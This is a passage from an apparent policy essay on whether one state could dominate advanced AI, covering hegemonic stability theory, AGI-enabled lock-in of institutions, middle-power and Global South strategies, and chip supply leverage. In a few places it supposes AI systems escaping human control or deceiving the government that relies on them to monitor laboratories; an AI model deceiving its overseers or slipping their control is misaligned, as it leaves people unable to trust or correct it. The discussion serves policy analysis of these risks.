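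Hegemonic stability theory holds that international order is most stable when one dominant state provides and enforces it. The theory grew out of the economic historian Charles Kindleberger's attempt, in a 1973 book, to explain the Great Depression. Kindleberger thought a stable world economy needed "one stabilizer" (quoted in a book review from the Independent Institute, an American think tank), a country that would keep its market open to goods nobody else would buy, lend abroad when others stopped, and rescue banks in a panic. Britain did this before 1914, but by 1929 it could no longer afford to, and the United States was not yet willing. *IR Folks from Times Past* (2012), a blog on the history of international relations as a field, quotes Kindleberger's verdict that "British inability and United States unwillingness" made the Depression so deep and long.

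Kindleberger later thought, in *The 1930s and the 1980s* (1988), that governments had handled war debts, exchange rates and tariffs better after the Second World War than after the First, and that growing economic knowledge might account for this as well as American leadership. Growing knowledge might also help with AI, because methods for building it safely could spread without any state ruling the others.

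The theory depends on order being a public good, which everybody enjoys whether or not they contribute. Small countries will wait for others to provide it, but a country so large that its own share of the benefit exceeds the whole cost will provide it alone. *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* (Gowa 1989) reviews critics who doubted that free trade is a public good, since a government can raise tariffs against one country and not another. Safety from AI fits the theory better, because if no AI ever wipes out humanity, every country benefits, including those that did nothing to prevent it.

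But although a stabiliser can lend money without anyone's permission, it can't take precautions on other countries' behalf. One reckless laboratory anywhere could cause the disaster, so an AI hegemon would have to stop other governments from doing things they wanted to do. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, separates a "benevolent" version of the theory from a "coercive" one. A benevolent hegemon pays for order and lets smaller countries benefit for free. A coercive one makes them contribute, and it may take more than order costs. The single-state plan for AI is coercive, and its offer to share benefits is an attempt to make it less so. Governments that feared AI as much as the winner did might welcome the policing, but a government that thought the danger exaggerated, as many in Beijing seem to, would see only an attempt to hold it back.

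### Whether order needs its founder

Snidal's main objection is that several large states can provide order together, and may do it better than a hegemon. He argues that a hegemon's decline can therefore leave everyone better off, including the hegemon. Suppose, for illustration, that each unit of effort on AI safety costs 1, and *x* units bring the world a benefit of 20√*x*. A hegemon that receives half the benefit will fund only 25 units, because the next would cost it more than it gained. If three equal powers each receive 30 per cent and act together, they will fund 81.

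| Who pays | Units of effort | Benefit to the world | What the leading state keeps after its costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hegemon with half the benefit | 25 | 100 | 25 |
| Three powers with 30% each | 81 | 180 | 27 |

The former hegemon does slightly better as one of three, and the rest of the world does much better. But each of the three would prefer to let the others contribute. If one stopped contributing and the other two adjusted their effort and carried on, it would keep 36 instead of 27. If its departure led a second to give up as well, it would keep only 18. Joint provision is therefore stable only if each power believes that the others would respond to cheating. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed with Snidal that cooperation can survive a hegemon's decline, but thought Snidal's defence of the claim was faulty and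 offered a different model to support it.

Only a few states could build frontier AI soon, which supports Snidal's argument because a small group can notice cheating and respond to it. His argument is weaker if one of those states thinks it can win the race outright. The example assumes that the powers want the same thing and disagree only about how much each should contribute.

Robert Keohane, a political scientist, gave another reason why order might outlast a hegemon. In *The demand for international regimes* (1982), he described hegemonic stability theory as the view that strong international rules develop more easily when one state holds most of the power. In *After Hegemony* (1984), he accepted that a hegemon makes such rules easier to create, but argued that keeping them is easier than creating them. Once they exist, they give governments information about each other, make bargaining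 easier and let each country build a reputation worth protecting. The United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold in 1971, but the International Monetary Fund survived, and the trade agreement of 1947 grew into the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995. However, the WTO has had no working appeals body since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

Keohane's argument applies to rules that members find useful, so it covers some of what an AI regime would do. Most governments would want early warning of an escaped model whoever was in charge, but they might be much less keen to preserve a ban that the winner had forced on them. After the First World War the victors limited the German army to 100,000 men and sent inspectors to check. The inspectors left in 1927, and Hitler openly repudiated the limits in 1935 without serious resistance. After the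 Second World War West Germany promised not to make nuclear weapons as it was joining NATO, and reunited Germany renewed the promise in 1990. Both sets of limits followed a defeat, but only the second came with an alliance that protected Germany and so gave it a reason to comply.

A hegemon may also spread its rules without forcing anyone. *Hegemonic Globalization* (Broner, Martin and colleagues, 2024), a draft marked preliminary, presents a model in which countries trade more when their policies are alike. Small countries copy the policies of the largest market and so come to resemble each other. When a second large market appears, this process can reverse and trade can shrink, helping some countries and harming others. A country that dominated the AI market could spread safety standards in the same way, by requiring them of anyone who wanted to buy or sell there. With two large markets,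 one American and one Chinese, countries might divide between two sets of standards.

### Why dominance has usually faded

In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), Robert Gilpin explained why dominant states decline. A rising state expands until further expansion costs more than it brings in. It must then pay for armies, allies and the defence of distant interests, and these costs tend to rise faster than its income. Meanwhile, other countries adopt its methods and grow faster than it does. Once its commitments exceed its means, it must find more resources or reduce its commitments. Gilpin thought that a great war had usually resolved this imbalance. Britain instead reduced its commitments after 1900 by allying with Japan, settling its colonial disputes with France and Russia, and leaving the Western Hemisphere to the United States.

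The costs Gilpin describes would rise for an AI hegemon even if no rival grew, because training keeps getting cheaper and the hegemon would have more organisations to watch every year. But AI might do the watching, and the hegemon's economy might grow fast enough to pay for it. Whether the hegemon declines depends on whether its costs or its economy grows faster, and nobody can measure either yet.

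After the Soviet collapse, political scientists disagreed about how long American dominance would last. Christopher Layne predicted in 1993 that new great powers would rise and end it between 2000 and 2010. In 1999 William Wohlforth replied that the United States led in every kind of power, by so much that other states would see no point in trying to match it. He thought this made the world more peaceful, because great powers fight most over who leads, and that American dominance might last as long as the Cold War had. Both were partly right, since China did rise, but later than Layne expected. Its economy, measured at market exchange rates, grew from about a ninth the size of the American one in 1999 to nearly two-thirds in 2024.

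Wohlforth's argument would apply more strongly to a state with a decisive lead in AI, since resistance would look even more hopeless. But his claim that dominance brings peace is doubtful. Nuno Monteiro pointed out in 2011 that the first two decades of American dominance made up less than a tenth of the country's history but more than a quarter of its time at war. A dominant state has no equal to fight, but it clashes with smaller countries that resist the order and have no strong ally to protect them. In a 2014 book Monteiro added that dominance can last, because nuclear weapons make the other major powers secure enough to accept it, provided the dominant state leaves them room to grow.

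The AI plan is hard to reconcile with that condition. Washington could tolerate much defiance from Iraq or North Korea because neither could end the world. An AI hegemon could not safely ignore even a small country that was building a dangerous system. It would also deny the major powers a technology they consider essential to their growth, which is the policy Monteiro thought most likely to make them resist. Weaker states might also band together against it.

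In *After Victory* (2001), John Ikenberry studied the settlements that followed great wars and concluded that a wise winner limits its own power by joining institutions that give weaker states a voice. The United States did this with its allies after 1945 through NATO and the new economic bodies. The weaker states get some protection from domination, which makes the order more acceptable to them, and the winner gets an order that outlasts its advantage.

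The bargain makes sense for a winner that expects to decline. Suppose a winner that exploits its position gains 10 units a year for ten years and then, weakened and resented, 2 a year for the next twenty, a total of 140. If it binds itself, it gains 7 a year for all thirty years, or 210. But if its dominance never faded, exploitation would bring 300. With these numbers, a winner that saw more than about a 44 per cent chance of permanent dominance would selfishly do better not to bind itself. Ikenberry's reason for restraint therefore depends on the winner expecting to decline, and advanced AI might remove that expectation.

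### How AI could make rule permanent

*AGI and Lock-in*, a 2022 paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, says that a feature of the world becomes locked in when its long-run outcome goes from notably uncertain to much less uncertain. By this definition, if an American victory made some futures far more likely and a Chinese victory made others far more likely, either could be a lock-in even if governments kept changing. The paper argues that AGI would allow an institution to pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

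The philosopher William MacAskill sets out the mechanism in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagines a hegemon that wants to keep a constitution in force for ever. It would take four steps:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives that AGI the means, for instance by making every military and police robot obey the constitution and prevent anyone from building robots that don't.
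3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights in many places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. From time to time it reloads an original copy and has it check whether the AIs now in charge have drifted from their purpose.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. Human institutions drift because each generation understands its instructions a little differently, while computers can compare copies and correct errors. Suppose a stored digit has a one in a thousand chance of being corrupted each year, and a computer checks three copies every year and restores whatever the majority shows. A mistake then gets through only if at least two copies are corrupted in the same year, which has a chance of about three in a million.

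Other limits on power could fail too. Death might not end a ruler's control, because he might live much longer with better medicine or train an AI that closely imitated him. MacAskill asks what would have happened if Stalin had been able to fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Most of the minds in a later society might be AIs with preferences chosen by their makers, so a regime might have no discontented subjects. New technology has often overturned regimes, but that would stop once there was nothing left to invent. A hegemon would also have no competitor to expose its failures.

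A government wouldn't need all this at the start. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", rulers who are secure for ten years use that time to make themselves secure for another 20, then another 40, and so on. A regime with a 10 per cent chance of falling in each decade has a 35 per cent chance of lasting a century. If each stage is instead twice as long as the one before, with the same 10 per cent chance of falling in each, the regime has a 35 per cent chance of lasting more than 10,000 years.

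The same mechanism could protect people. Convergence Analysis supports its demand for lasting security with a calculation of catastrophic risk that has the same form, and a regime that could enforce a ban on dangerous AI for 10,000 years would easily meet that demand. Such a safeguard would use nearly the same machinery as a permanent tyranny. Nick Bostrom allowed that a singleton, or single world authority, might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. *What is lock in*, a survey of definitions on LessWrong, reports Riedel's view that an AGI singleton locks in its values if those values are stable. A singleton's values need not be stable.

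Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI, had relied on the idea that societies could stay stable for billions of years, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he named it among the weakest points of his case and called his treatment "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have since made a much more careful argument, but it concerns what would be technically possible, and it assumes that people can give an AGI a complicated goal and be sure that it has adopted it. If they can't, an attempt to lock in a constitution might lock in something else. MacAskill says only that lock-in events are likely enough to matter. For judging the single-state plan, whether a winner could entrench itself for the first few decades matters much more than whether its order could last trillions of years, and entrenchment for decades requires far less technology.

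### What could still undo it

During those decades the old causes of decline would still operate, although AI would weaken some of them.

Diffusion is the most reliable of these causes, and the plan's nonproliferation regime exists to stop it. If diffusion happened anyway, the resulting order might still be permanent. MacAskill points out that if defence became much easier than attack, several powers could each hold what they had indefinitely. The shares they held when this balance set in would then matter enormously.

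Many foreign commitments have ended because the government at home changed, without any military defeat. A democratic hegemon could elect a president who thought policing the world's data centres was a waste of money, or one who preferred to sell access to them. American chip controls have changed direction several times in two years. Such reversals are bad for a regime that must never lapse, but they also make it harder for one faction to entrench itself. A plan that protected enforcement from elections would remove an important check on the enforcers.

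Past hegemons overreached and ran short of soldiers and taxes. An AI hegemon with robot soldiers might avoid those shortages but could still overreach by demanding too much information and control. A government that tried to supervise every laboratory and large computer on Earth would depend on its own AI systems to report what was happening, and people could deceive those systems, or the systems might deceive the government.

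Loss of legitimacy has mattered because rulers needed people to carry out their orders. In the 1930s Britain governed some 350 million people in India with little more than a thousand senior civil servants, a growing number of them Indian, so it relied on the cooperation of millions of others. Ruling became much harder once large numbers withdrew that cooperation. In August 1991 Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament during an attempted coup. The coup collapsed within days, and the Soviet Union was gone by the end of the year despite its thousands of nuclear weapons. The robot soldiers that Aschenbrenner fears would have changed both outcomes. Freeing rulers from their dependence on people is probably the largest change that AI would make, but it would come with full automation of armies, police and offices, which would take longer than winning a race to superintelligence.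 Until then a winner would still need willing people at home and abroad, so others would have some power to make it keep its promises.

### A destination or a phase

Supporters of an American lead differ on what it is for, although the first steps of their plans look the same. The Special Competitive Studies Project wants dominance for a century, and Amodei's "eternal 1991" also implies a lasting lead. Aschenbrenner writes as if the emergency will end. MIRI's 2017 appeal called for a stable period in which humanity could think.

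The case for lasting American dominance depends on the United States remaining well governed for as long as it dominates. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill doubts that anyone can count on this. He thinks even democratic countries could well become autocratic once nobody needs human workers or soldiers, and he would prefer that no single country become hegemonic after AGI.

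If dominance is a phase, the winner only has to reduce the danger to a low level and hand over to a better order without causing a new crisis. Barnett and Scher, who oppose the whole strategy, think a project that went ahead anyway should aim to stabilise the global order and allow careful reflection on humanity's future. They ask how little interference in other countries would be enough. They also suggest that a project might seek one strategic capability instead of general superintelligence, to lower the risk of losing control. A government that could find and disable secret data centres but had no superintelligence would also have fewer means to make its rule permanent, so a narrower project might be easier to end.

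One state's dominance could lead to several other arrangements. Rivals might sign a treaty once the winner had shown that it could stop a race and would not exploit its position. An international body might take over the inspections and perhaps the leading AI systems, much as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed for atomic energy. Or the world might enter what philosophers call a "long reflection", a period of safety in which people work out what they value before making choices they can't reverse. These arrangements could also follow one another. However, a long reflection supervised by one government would probably favour that government's views even if it meant well, since it would decide who took part and when the period ended.

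A project meant to be temporary can become permanent without anyone announcing it. MacAskill observes that its managers must decide early whom the superintelligence obeys, and that the obvious answer is the project's own governing board. If superintelligent workers then did nearly all of the world's work, that board could become something like a world government, even if its members had never sought that role. The rules they had hurriedly adopted for a research programme would serve as its constitution.

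### What would make a phase end

MacAskill wants major new laws and institutions for AI to expire unless somebody renews them. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who told Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill adds that if AI compressed decades of change into months, a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a set number of calendar years.

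His best precedent is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States led it, and other countries joined in 1964 under interim agreements, partly because the agreements were temporary. Talks on permanent terms began after five years, and the new agreements took effect four years after that. The American company Comsat had begun with about 61 per cent of the ownership, and the permanent rules stopped any member from casting more than 40 per cent of the votes. The deadline mattered because a global telephone network is worth little without other countries, which gave them bargaining power. An AI hegemon might need its partners much less by the time the deadline arrived.

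Other deadlines have been less effective. Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act more than 50 times. When it passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 2001, it set 16 surveillance powers to expire in 2005, but it later made 14 of them permanent and kept extending the other two until 2020. Officials could argue each time that the danger remained, and with AI they would probably be right, so no sensible government would let a sunset clause end the controls. The clause should instead keep the controls but end the winner's sole command of them, with inspections passing to a named international body on a fixed date unless many governments agree to wait.

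Somebody must also be able to enforce the deadline, which is the argument for shared control of key systems. From 1959 to 1963 Britain had American Thor missiles that could be launched only if a British and an American officer each turned a key. Engineers could divide the key to an AI's encrypted weights among five governments so that any three could unlock it. No single government could then use the model alone or block the others from using it. Unlike a missile crew, however, a state that held the data centres and the engineers could build a replacement by training another model. Shared control would therefore have to cover the chips as well, and inspectors would have to confirm that there was no duplicate project.

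The technology behind lock-in might make a winner's promise to hand over power more credible. MacAskill suggests that two countries could give all of their military and police AIs the goal of upholding a treaty and inspect each other's systems to confirm it. A winner that did this could not easily break its promise, which would remove much of the commitment problem that makes rivals want to strike first. The scheme would require a far better understanding of how AI models work internally than anyone has now. MacAskill also wants such treaties to be temporary, because one that nobody could ever revise would itself be a lock-in.

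### Why a winner might keep hold

Barnett and Scher ask how a project could give its leaders proper incentives to change course when those in power "may have to give it up". MacAskill explains why even well-meaning leaders might refuse. Power helps people protect whatever they value, so almost everyone with a cause has a reason to keep it. A decent government might think it reckless to step aside if fascists could take its place. Longer lives would let rulers enjoy power for longer, and the surveillance that guards against home-made viruses would also reveal conspiracies against the government. At each renewal date, the officials who knew most about the danger would stand to lose their jobs if it had passed.

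States have sometimes given up power on schedule. In 1934 Congress promised independence to the Philippines, an American colony, after a ten-year transition. The Philippines became independent on 4 July 1946, even though Japan had occupied the islands for much of that time. Idealism played a part, but American sugar and dairy farmers also wanted protection from Philippine competition, and unions wanted to keep Filipino workers out. The United States kept military bases there until 1992. The deadline held because influential Americans expected to gain from independence and because Washington kept what it cared about most. An AI project would create few groups with an interest in ending its dominance, because its contractors, security agencies and shareholders would gain from continuing.

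The best time to agree on an end to one state's dominance is therefore before anyone has won. MacAskill points out that a guaranteed four-fifths of an enormous prize is worth far more to a country than a four-in-five chance of the whole, because wealth beyond a certain point adds little. This gives a government a reason to share while it is unsure of victory, but not once it has won. The countries best placed to insist on terms are those whose factories the project needs, such as the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, and they would have to do so before the winner could make its own machines.

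## How middle powers and the Global South would respond

Most countries have nothing as valuable to withhold as Dutch chipmaking machines or Taiwanese chips, but a single-state plan would still depend on them. Some would have to host data centres or stop smugglers, and nearly all would have to admit inspectors.

Middle powers are states with real economic or technological weight that lead neither in AI nor in military power. Clingendael's *Geostrategic Perspective 2026 2040* (2026), a Dutch foresight study, applies the term to states ranging from India and Russia at the top to the Netherlands and Egypt at the bottom. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some say, through its market, influence or rules, over how companies use their models there.

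### Joining, balancing and hedging

Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states band together against whichever country threatens them most, which isn't always the most powerful one. They judge a threat by a country's total strength, nearness, ability to attack and apparent intentions. Western Europe and Japan therefore sided with the United States during the Cold War, although the United States was stronger than the Soviet Union.

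Superintelligence would make the leader much stronger and better able to attack, and hacking tools would make distance matter less. Other governments would then have to judge the threat mostly by what they thought the leader intended. Walt also expected weak states to side with a threatening power when they had no allies to turn to. A growing American lead might therefore make resistance more attractive at first and hopeless later. A government hoping to balance against the leader would have to start early, when the danger was hardest to see.

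Robert Pape used the term "soft balancing" in 2005 for resistance that stops short of a military alliance. Countries refuse to let the strong state use their territory, delay it through international procedures, and trade more with one another. In March 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil, and France and Germany opposed the war at the United Nations. The United States invaded anyway, so soft balancing may make a policy harder to carry out without stopping it. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth replied to Pape that governments often resisted in these ways for ordinary reasons of their own rather than to check American power.

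Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four strategies: specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing sovereignty with other countries, and hedging. States outside the race have roughly these choices, plus balancing.

| Choice | When it makes most sense | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Join the leader | The country faces a serious threat, has little technology of its own and trusts the leader | It loses its influence once the leader no longer needs help |
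| Balance against the leader | The leader looks aggressive but is still within reach | Retaliation, worst for whoever moves first |
| Hedge | Two rivals both want the country's favour | Suspicion from both, and the expense of running several systems |
| Bargain for a price | The country controls something the leader can't soon replace | Its leverage shrinks as the leader finds substitutes |
| Build a joint alternative | Several countries trust each other and can raise a great deal of money | Delay, and quarrels over who hosts and leads it |

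The leading state could later shut out an ally that joined its project, as the US did to Britain after the Second World War. Aschenbrenner's model for close allies is the Quebec Agreement on the atomic bomb, but in 1946 the US Congress passed a law that stopped the sharing of nuclear secrets, even with Britain. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, and full cooperation resumed only in 1958, after it had also tested a hydrogen bomb. A country that lost access to a superintelligence would find it much harder to build its own.

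Hedging has a better record when two powers compete for a country's support. In the 1950s India obtained steelworks from the Soviet Union, West Germany and Britain. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) finds similar behaviour over AI in South Korea, Singapore and India, which delay commitments, align with each power on only some issues, and mediate between rival sets of rules. Hedging over AI works only as long as Chinese models are good enough to replace American ones.

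### What the rest of the world controls

Chip production gives a few middle powers the most leverage. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of those chips. In 2025, two South Korean companies sold roughly 80% of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and Japanese firms supplied about 90% of the most advanced photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals used in printing chips.

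If the American stock of AI chips doubles every year, a one-year halt in deliveries from Taiwan would leave the United States with about half the chips it had expected by the end of that year. If the computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated, the halt would set American developers back about eight months, as long as the highest estimate of their lead over China. Taiwan alone could therefore erase that lead, but this would help China, the country Taiwan fears most.

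The United States also has leverage over its suppliers. ASML's machines use light sources from its San Diego subsidiary, and American export rules can cover equipment that foreigners make with American technology. In 2022 such rules drew Japan and the Netherlands unwillingly into the contest with China, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. TSMC expects to eventually have about 30 per cent of its most advanced capacity in Arizona, which would weaken Taiwan's leverage over the United States.

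The Gulf states offer money, energy and speed. The United Arab Emirates plans a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, enough for about 3.5 million H100 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each. Chatham House describes the UAE's alignment with Washington as a choice made from strength, in which it gave up hopes of full technological independence in return for access to American models and investment. But the owners of the chips could send future shipments elsewhere, and Iran's attacks on data centres in March 2026 gave them a reason to do so.

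Mineral exporters have less leverage over AI than their share of world mining suggests. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines around 70 per cent of the world's cobalt, and the price rose sharply after it suspended exports in 2025. But cobalt matters much more for batteries than for chips. China refines most of the world's cobalt and around 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, so it holds much of the leverage over minerals.

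The European Union can use its market, which accounts for about a sixth of world output, as leverage. American companies have changed their products to comply with its rules. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, thinks middle powers' attempts to constrain frontier developers with domestic regulation were always marginal and are now counterproductive. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* reports his view that the urge for technological sovereignty leaves these states on a "permanent periphery". He is probably right that a fine would not stop a government project, though it might matter to a company that must sell abroad to pay for its chips.

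Seven countries other than the United States and China have nuclear weapons. Russia has about 4,300 warheads in its military stockpile, and the other six have about 1,000 between them, including some 290 in France and 225 in Britain. These weapons can deter an invasion, but a threat to use them over a foreign research programme would be hard to believe. Britain draws its missiles from a pool it shares with the United States, which makes it an unlikely nuclear opponent of an American project.

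### Plans written for middle powers

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that if superpowers race without any international agreement, one of them will dominate everyone, humanity will lose control of AI, or the laggards will start a war. Middle powers can't compete and can't stop the race on their own, so many may ally with one superpower and hope it wins. The paper calls this the "Vassal's Wager".

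Suppose a middle power thinks its patron has a 60 per cent chance of winning, an 80 per cent chance of keeping control of its AI, a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a major war, and a 70 per cent chance of respecting its ally afterwards. Joining the patron would then turn out well only about 30 per cent of the time. This figure understates the case for joining, because a neutral country would face the same risks of war and runaway AI. Without those two risks, the chance is 42 per cent. Joining is the better choice if a neutral country would have less than a 42 per cent chance of decent treatment from whoever won, unless joining also made the race more dangerous.

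Forethought has published a plan in which middle powers help the United States beat China and in return insist on access to the best American models on the same commercial terms as American companies. They could host data centres, invest in AI companies and use AI widely, so that cutting them off would be expensive. Forethought thinks access might be enough to keep them prosperous, because AI creates most of its value in combination with factories, skilled workers and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States.

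The plan also requires a credible threat to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China if Washington refuses. Taiwan could hardly make that threat, and Japan and South Korea rely on American troops. The Netherlands could make it more easily, but American export rules would get in the way. The threat is therefore weakest in the countries whose products matter most. A milder threat to slow deliveries to everyone might be more credible.

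Once superintelligence was near, allies would ask for kill switches on American data centres, and for AI that refused to help Washington crush them. Forethought acknowledges that making this refusal binding would mean permanently handing military and political power to an AI, which Americans might think insane. Inspectors would have to verify how developers had trained the model, and also that no group of people, with or without other AIs, could ever overpower it.

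Middle powers could also try to stop the race. A companion proposal to the "Vassal's Wager" paper builds on the verification rules in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI's agreement would begin with the United States and China, but a coalition of other countries could start the companion proposal's agreement. Its members would restrict trade in AI hardware and services with outsiders and agree in advance on penalties for each dangerous step, up to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases members could claim a right of self-defence, though the UN Charter recognises that right only "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers would reject the claim.

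The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both world output and world population. The EU and India could meet both conditions by themselves, with about 21 per cent of output and 23 per cent of people. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia have about 30 per cent of output but only 9 per cent of people, so rich democracies could not bring the agreement into force without large poorer countries. Washington or Beijing could try to break up the coalition by offering India a separate deal. The plan also has to work before the superpowers think they are close to winning, because after that they might accept almost any temporary economic loss.

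A more drastic proposal extends Mutual Assured AI Malfunction to every participating country. An international body would gather most frontier computing at a few sites, which about 30 per cent of its members could vote to shut down. If the body became dangerous, states with the means could attack the sites. France and Britain would first warn others which AI developments they might act against, then escalate through sanctions and sabotage before considering missiles. To prevail in a standoff, though, France would have to care more about stopping an American project than Americans cared about finishing it. The proposal leaves open whether the approach would do more good than harm.

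Countries could respond by building a shared AI project. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The consortium would need the superpowers' consent. Chatham House points to growing interest in a project more like Airbus, the aircraft maker that European countries formed to compete with larger rivals.

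Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes a more modest aim, "modular sovereignty". Europe, Japan and South Korea would share large training runs, computing and energy, but keep control of how they used the results. They would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and other systems where customers care who is in charge. Even this would probably cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds amount to tens of billions. The plan would make it less damaging to be cut off by the United States or China, but it would not produce a rival superintelligence.

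### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

Most American allies have joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. It had 24 signatories by September 2026, according to Brookings. Jacob Helberg, the official in charge, told the Hudson Institute that American-led systems must become "the global default". Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics call the group non-binding, unfocused and too centred on the United States. It also leaves out Canada and Mexico.

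On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting sensitive technologies and infrastructure. The partners were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). Taiwan and the Netherlands, which matter most to chip production, were not among them. Tseng (2026) reported in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* that the Chinese foreign ministry objected to "exclusive groupings".

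Many of the same governments are trying to depend less on American AI. The American order that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026 showed allies that they could lose access overnight. Japan is backing Noetra, a company with 44 investors that is developing models for robots and factories. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Even if each chip matched ten H100s, the total would be about 1 per cent of the computing power that Berg and Ho thought an American national project could gather. Washington could also still restrict the supply of chips. South Korea produced eight notable AI models in 2025, a good result for a country of its size, compared with 59 in the United States and 35 in China.

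The European Union opened a tender in July 2026 for up to seven AI "gigafactories", with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from investors. The full €30 billion (about $35 billion) is about 5 per cent of what five American companies may spend on capital projects in 2026 alone. Brookings blames much of the delay on divisions among member states, which compete over sites, jobs and national champions.

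Some middle powers have also asked for restraint. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) reported that 20 countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, had called for measures to control frontier models. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates joined that statement and also signed the San Francisco declaration. They evidently see no contradiction between helping the leader and asking it to be careful, but they have not made their help conditional on its being careful. No state has yet balanced against the United States in Walt's sense.

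AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* suggests that middle powers keep their options open partly because neither superpower has clearly said what winning means. A public American bid for superintelligence would remove much of that uncertainty and force allies to choose a side.

### The Global South

Researchers at Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries, mostly in the northern hemisphere, had data centres specialised for AI. Countries in Africa, Latin America and much of Asia have less to bargain with and less to lose from a change in which country leads in AI. Their governments must rent access to AI or run it on hardware bought from foreign companies, so they are likely to judge a single-state plan first by whether it makes AI cheaper and more reliable for them.

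Chinese open models are attractive to these countries because nobody can withdraw them and a ministry can adapt them to local languages. AI Singapore, Singapore's national AI programme, had built its models for South-East Asian languages on American ones, but in 2025 it released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen. Under an executive order of July 2025, Washington promotes a more complete offer that combines chips, data centres, models and applications. A government without engineers may prefer that, but would then depend on American suppliers for everything from chips to software.

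Few governments want to choose between the United States and China. Kazakhstan signed up to Pax Silica in June 2026 and became a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization three weeks later. It has a data-centre deal worth up to $10 billion involving Nvidia, and it received a record $2.8 billion of Chinese investment in 2025, according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*. The State Department has said that trusted partners can't also participate substantively in initiatives that promote a competing vision. Brookings describes a draft American letter, obtained by Reuters, that similarly warns against "duplicative initiatives". The letter doesn't mention China, so the warning could also cover a joint project among America's own allies.

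Sovereign AI efforts are more modest in Latin America and Africa. A Chilean research centre led the development of Latam-GPT, a regional model launched in February 2026. The project built on Meta's Llama and had an initial budget of little more than half a million dollars. Brazil announced a much larger plan in 2024, worth 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) over four years, and has since joined China's organisation. In Kigali in April 2025, African governments proposed a $60 billion AI fund, but raising the money will be much harder. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) warns that many middle-income states could end up with low-value roles, such as hosting data centres.

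Middle powers and countries of the Global South have mostly used their votes at the United Nations to support wider participation in AI governance. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the 40 members of a new scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. India hosted an international AI summit in New Delhi the same month. More than 80 governments, including those of the United States and China, endorsed the summit's declaration, which relied on voluntary cooperation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

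The votes can't stop an American project, but they show that Washington would find it hard to present a regime it designed as the world's choice. Legitimacy would matter because local police and customs officers would have to enforce the rules. An official in Kuala Lumpur or Nairobi who thinks the rules protect a foreign monopoly has little reason to search a warehouse for chips.

The nuclear bargain has left many governments suspicious of regimes that allow a technology to some countries and forbid it to others. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises countries as nuclear powers only if they exploded a bomb before 1967, and India, which refused to sign, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". In 2017, 122 countries, most of them in the Global South, voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear power has joined it. An AI regime that allowed only one country to have superintelligence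 would be even more unequal.

But the same countries have accepted restraint on equal terms. Latin American governments agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of their region in 1967, a year before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, and African governments did the same in 1996. Brazil and Argentina, which both once had secret nuclear programmes, have inspected each other's facilities since the early 1990s. Regional inspectors might likewise cause less resentment than American inspectors when checking AI data centres. But a single-state plan could not offer equal terms, because the winner would have to exempt itself from the restraints.

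India's case also suggests that a state can benefit from refusing to sign a treaty. In 2008 the countries that control nuclear exports agreed, under American pressure, to let India buy civilian nuclear technology, although it had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had kept its bombs. Washington wanted India as a partner against China. Pakistan, which had also refused to sign, wanted the same treatment and did not get it.

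## What citizens think, and who would control the winning state

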